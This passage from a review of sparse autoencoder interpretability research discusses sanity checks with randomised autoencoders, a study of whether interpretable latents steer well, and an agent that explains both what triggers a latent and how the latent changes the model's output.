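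The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, an automated test of when latents fire failed to favour the trained model. Bricken's team could tell the models apart because they also read the examples and checked the logit weights. Heap's team didn't ask people to rate the latents, so their result doesn't show that a careful rater would miss the difference. A rater who only has to say whether the top examples share a theme probably would miss it, because single-token latents pass that test easily.

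#### Randomising the autoencoder instead

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The latents in this version averaged 0.88 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for those of a normally trained autoencoder.

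This constraint still left training a lot of influence, because a direction of length 1 that contains 0.8 of a random direction can also contain 0.6 of any direction perpendicular to the random one. A stricter version fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so training could adjust only each latent's firing threshold and its contribution to the reconstruction. About 30% of those latents still scored above 0.7.

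The looser version also did as well as the normal autoencoder on a test of causal effects, scoring 0.73 to the normal one's 0.72. The researchers replaced some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. Testing causal effects instead of labels therefore doesn't automatically separate well-learned latents from partly random ones.

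Measures for images can have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that the average MonoSemanticity Score, the measure of image similarity that Pach's team proposed, differed little between trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. But Pach's team designed the score for single units, and an average could hide differences between individual units.

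### Whether interpretable latents are useful for steering

If the latents that people judge interpretable are real units of the model's computation, they should also be useful for controlling the model. One way is steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's internal activity while it writes. Steering with a latent for cake, for example, should make the model bring up cake.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared the two properties in 90 autoencoders, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. Their interpretability score is a language model's accuracy on a detection test. For steering, a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept ($C$), followed the user's instruction ($I$) and was fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

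$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A latent therefore scores zero if it adds so many mentions of cake that the text stops making sense.

The researchers then took every pair of autoencoders and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If there were no ties, this would mean that the two rankings agreed for about 65% of pairs and disagreed for 35%. The association varied a lot with sparsity:

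| Latents active per token (approximate) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 autoencoders, and only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. The six correlations average 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Interpretability scores are therefore a weak guide for choosing between autoencoders of similar sparsity.

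Many latents barely steer the model, so Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison using the latents whose amplification most changed the model's confidence in its next token. Selecting these latents improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to about zero. The paper's outline suggests that they recalculated only the steering score for the selected latents. If so, they compared the steering of a few unusual latents with the interpretability of the whole autoencoder, and a weak correlation isn't surprising.

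The study shows that a latent with a good label doesn't always steer well, but latents that steer badly may still be real units. The labels come from text that activates the latent, while the steering score depends on whether the output expresses that label. A latent that fires on text about cats and makes the model more likely to write "cute" would score badly if the judge was looking for cats, even though its effect is clear and consistent.

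### Judging the trigger and the effect together

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use that cat latent in *From Input to Output* to illustrate why they describe both what activates a latent and how it affects the model's output. They built an agent, a language model that can run experiments, to write three interpretations of each latent. The first describes the text that activates the latent, the second describes the tokens that become more likely when the agent amplifies it, and the third explains how the two are connected.

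Each interpretation has its own test. For the first, a language model writes text that should activate the latent and similar text that shouldn't, and the latent must behave as expected on at least 80% of each. The second must cover the tokens that amplification promotes but not those it suppresses. The third must score at least 4 when a language model rates it from 1 to 5.

Of 250 latents from Gemma 2 2B, 215 passed the first two tests. Liu and colleagues sorted these by how the trigger and the effect were related, using a language model's classifications and their own review:

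| Relation | Share | Example trigger | Example of promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different concepts with a clear connection | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The researchers conclude that a label for the trigger often misses the effect. This is more serious in some rows than in others. Someone who knows only that a latent responds to tourism wouldn't be surprised that it promotes "Malibu", and might even call that the same concept. The problem is worse for the "progress" latent. A rater who saw only the snippets could label it clearly and accurately without knowing that it makes British English more likely. This latent also fails the requirement from Bricken's team that the two interpretations be consistent.

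Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders then judged 40 latents, chosen to include low, medium and high scores. Neither saw the other's answers or the system's scores. For each latent, they rated the explanation of the connection from 1 to 5 for plausibility and chose one of the three relations.

The experts' plausibility ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865. The experts agreed on whether the explanation deserved at least a 4 for 37 of the 40 latents (92.5%). For these decisions, Cohen's κ, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.826. For the full ratings, a version of κ that penalises large disagreements more was 0.841. The experts agreed less about the relation between trigger and effect, choosing the same one of the three relations for 28 latents (70%, κ = 0.576). The percentages in the table above are therefore less precise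 than they look.

The system's own scores correlated with the two raters' plausibility ratings at 0.809 and 0.777, which supports using a language model in place of a person for this judgment. It is less clear whether the judgment is about the model's computation. The promoted tokens are a measured effect, because the agent changed the latent and recorded what happened. The explanation connecting those tokens to the trigger is an account that a reader may or may not find convincing. The agent could revise this explanation for up to ten rounds, using feedback from a language model that rated how well supported it was. The share of latents passing all three tests rose from 8% to 80% during these revisions.

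Some of that improvement surely comes from better evidence, since the agent could also run new experiments. But a capable language model can find a link between almost any two topics. To measure this effect, researchers could pair one latent's trigger with another latent's promoted tokens, have the agent explain the false connection, and ask raters to judge that explanation alongside explanations of real pairs.
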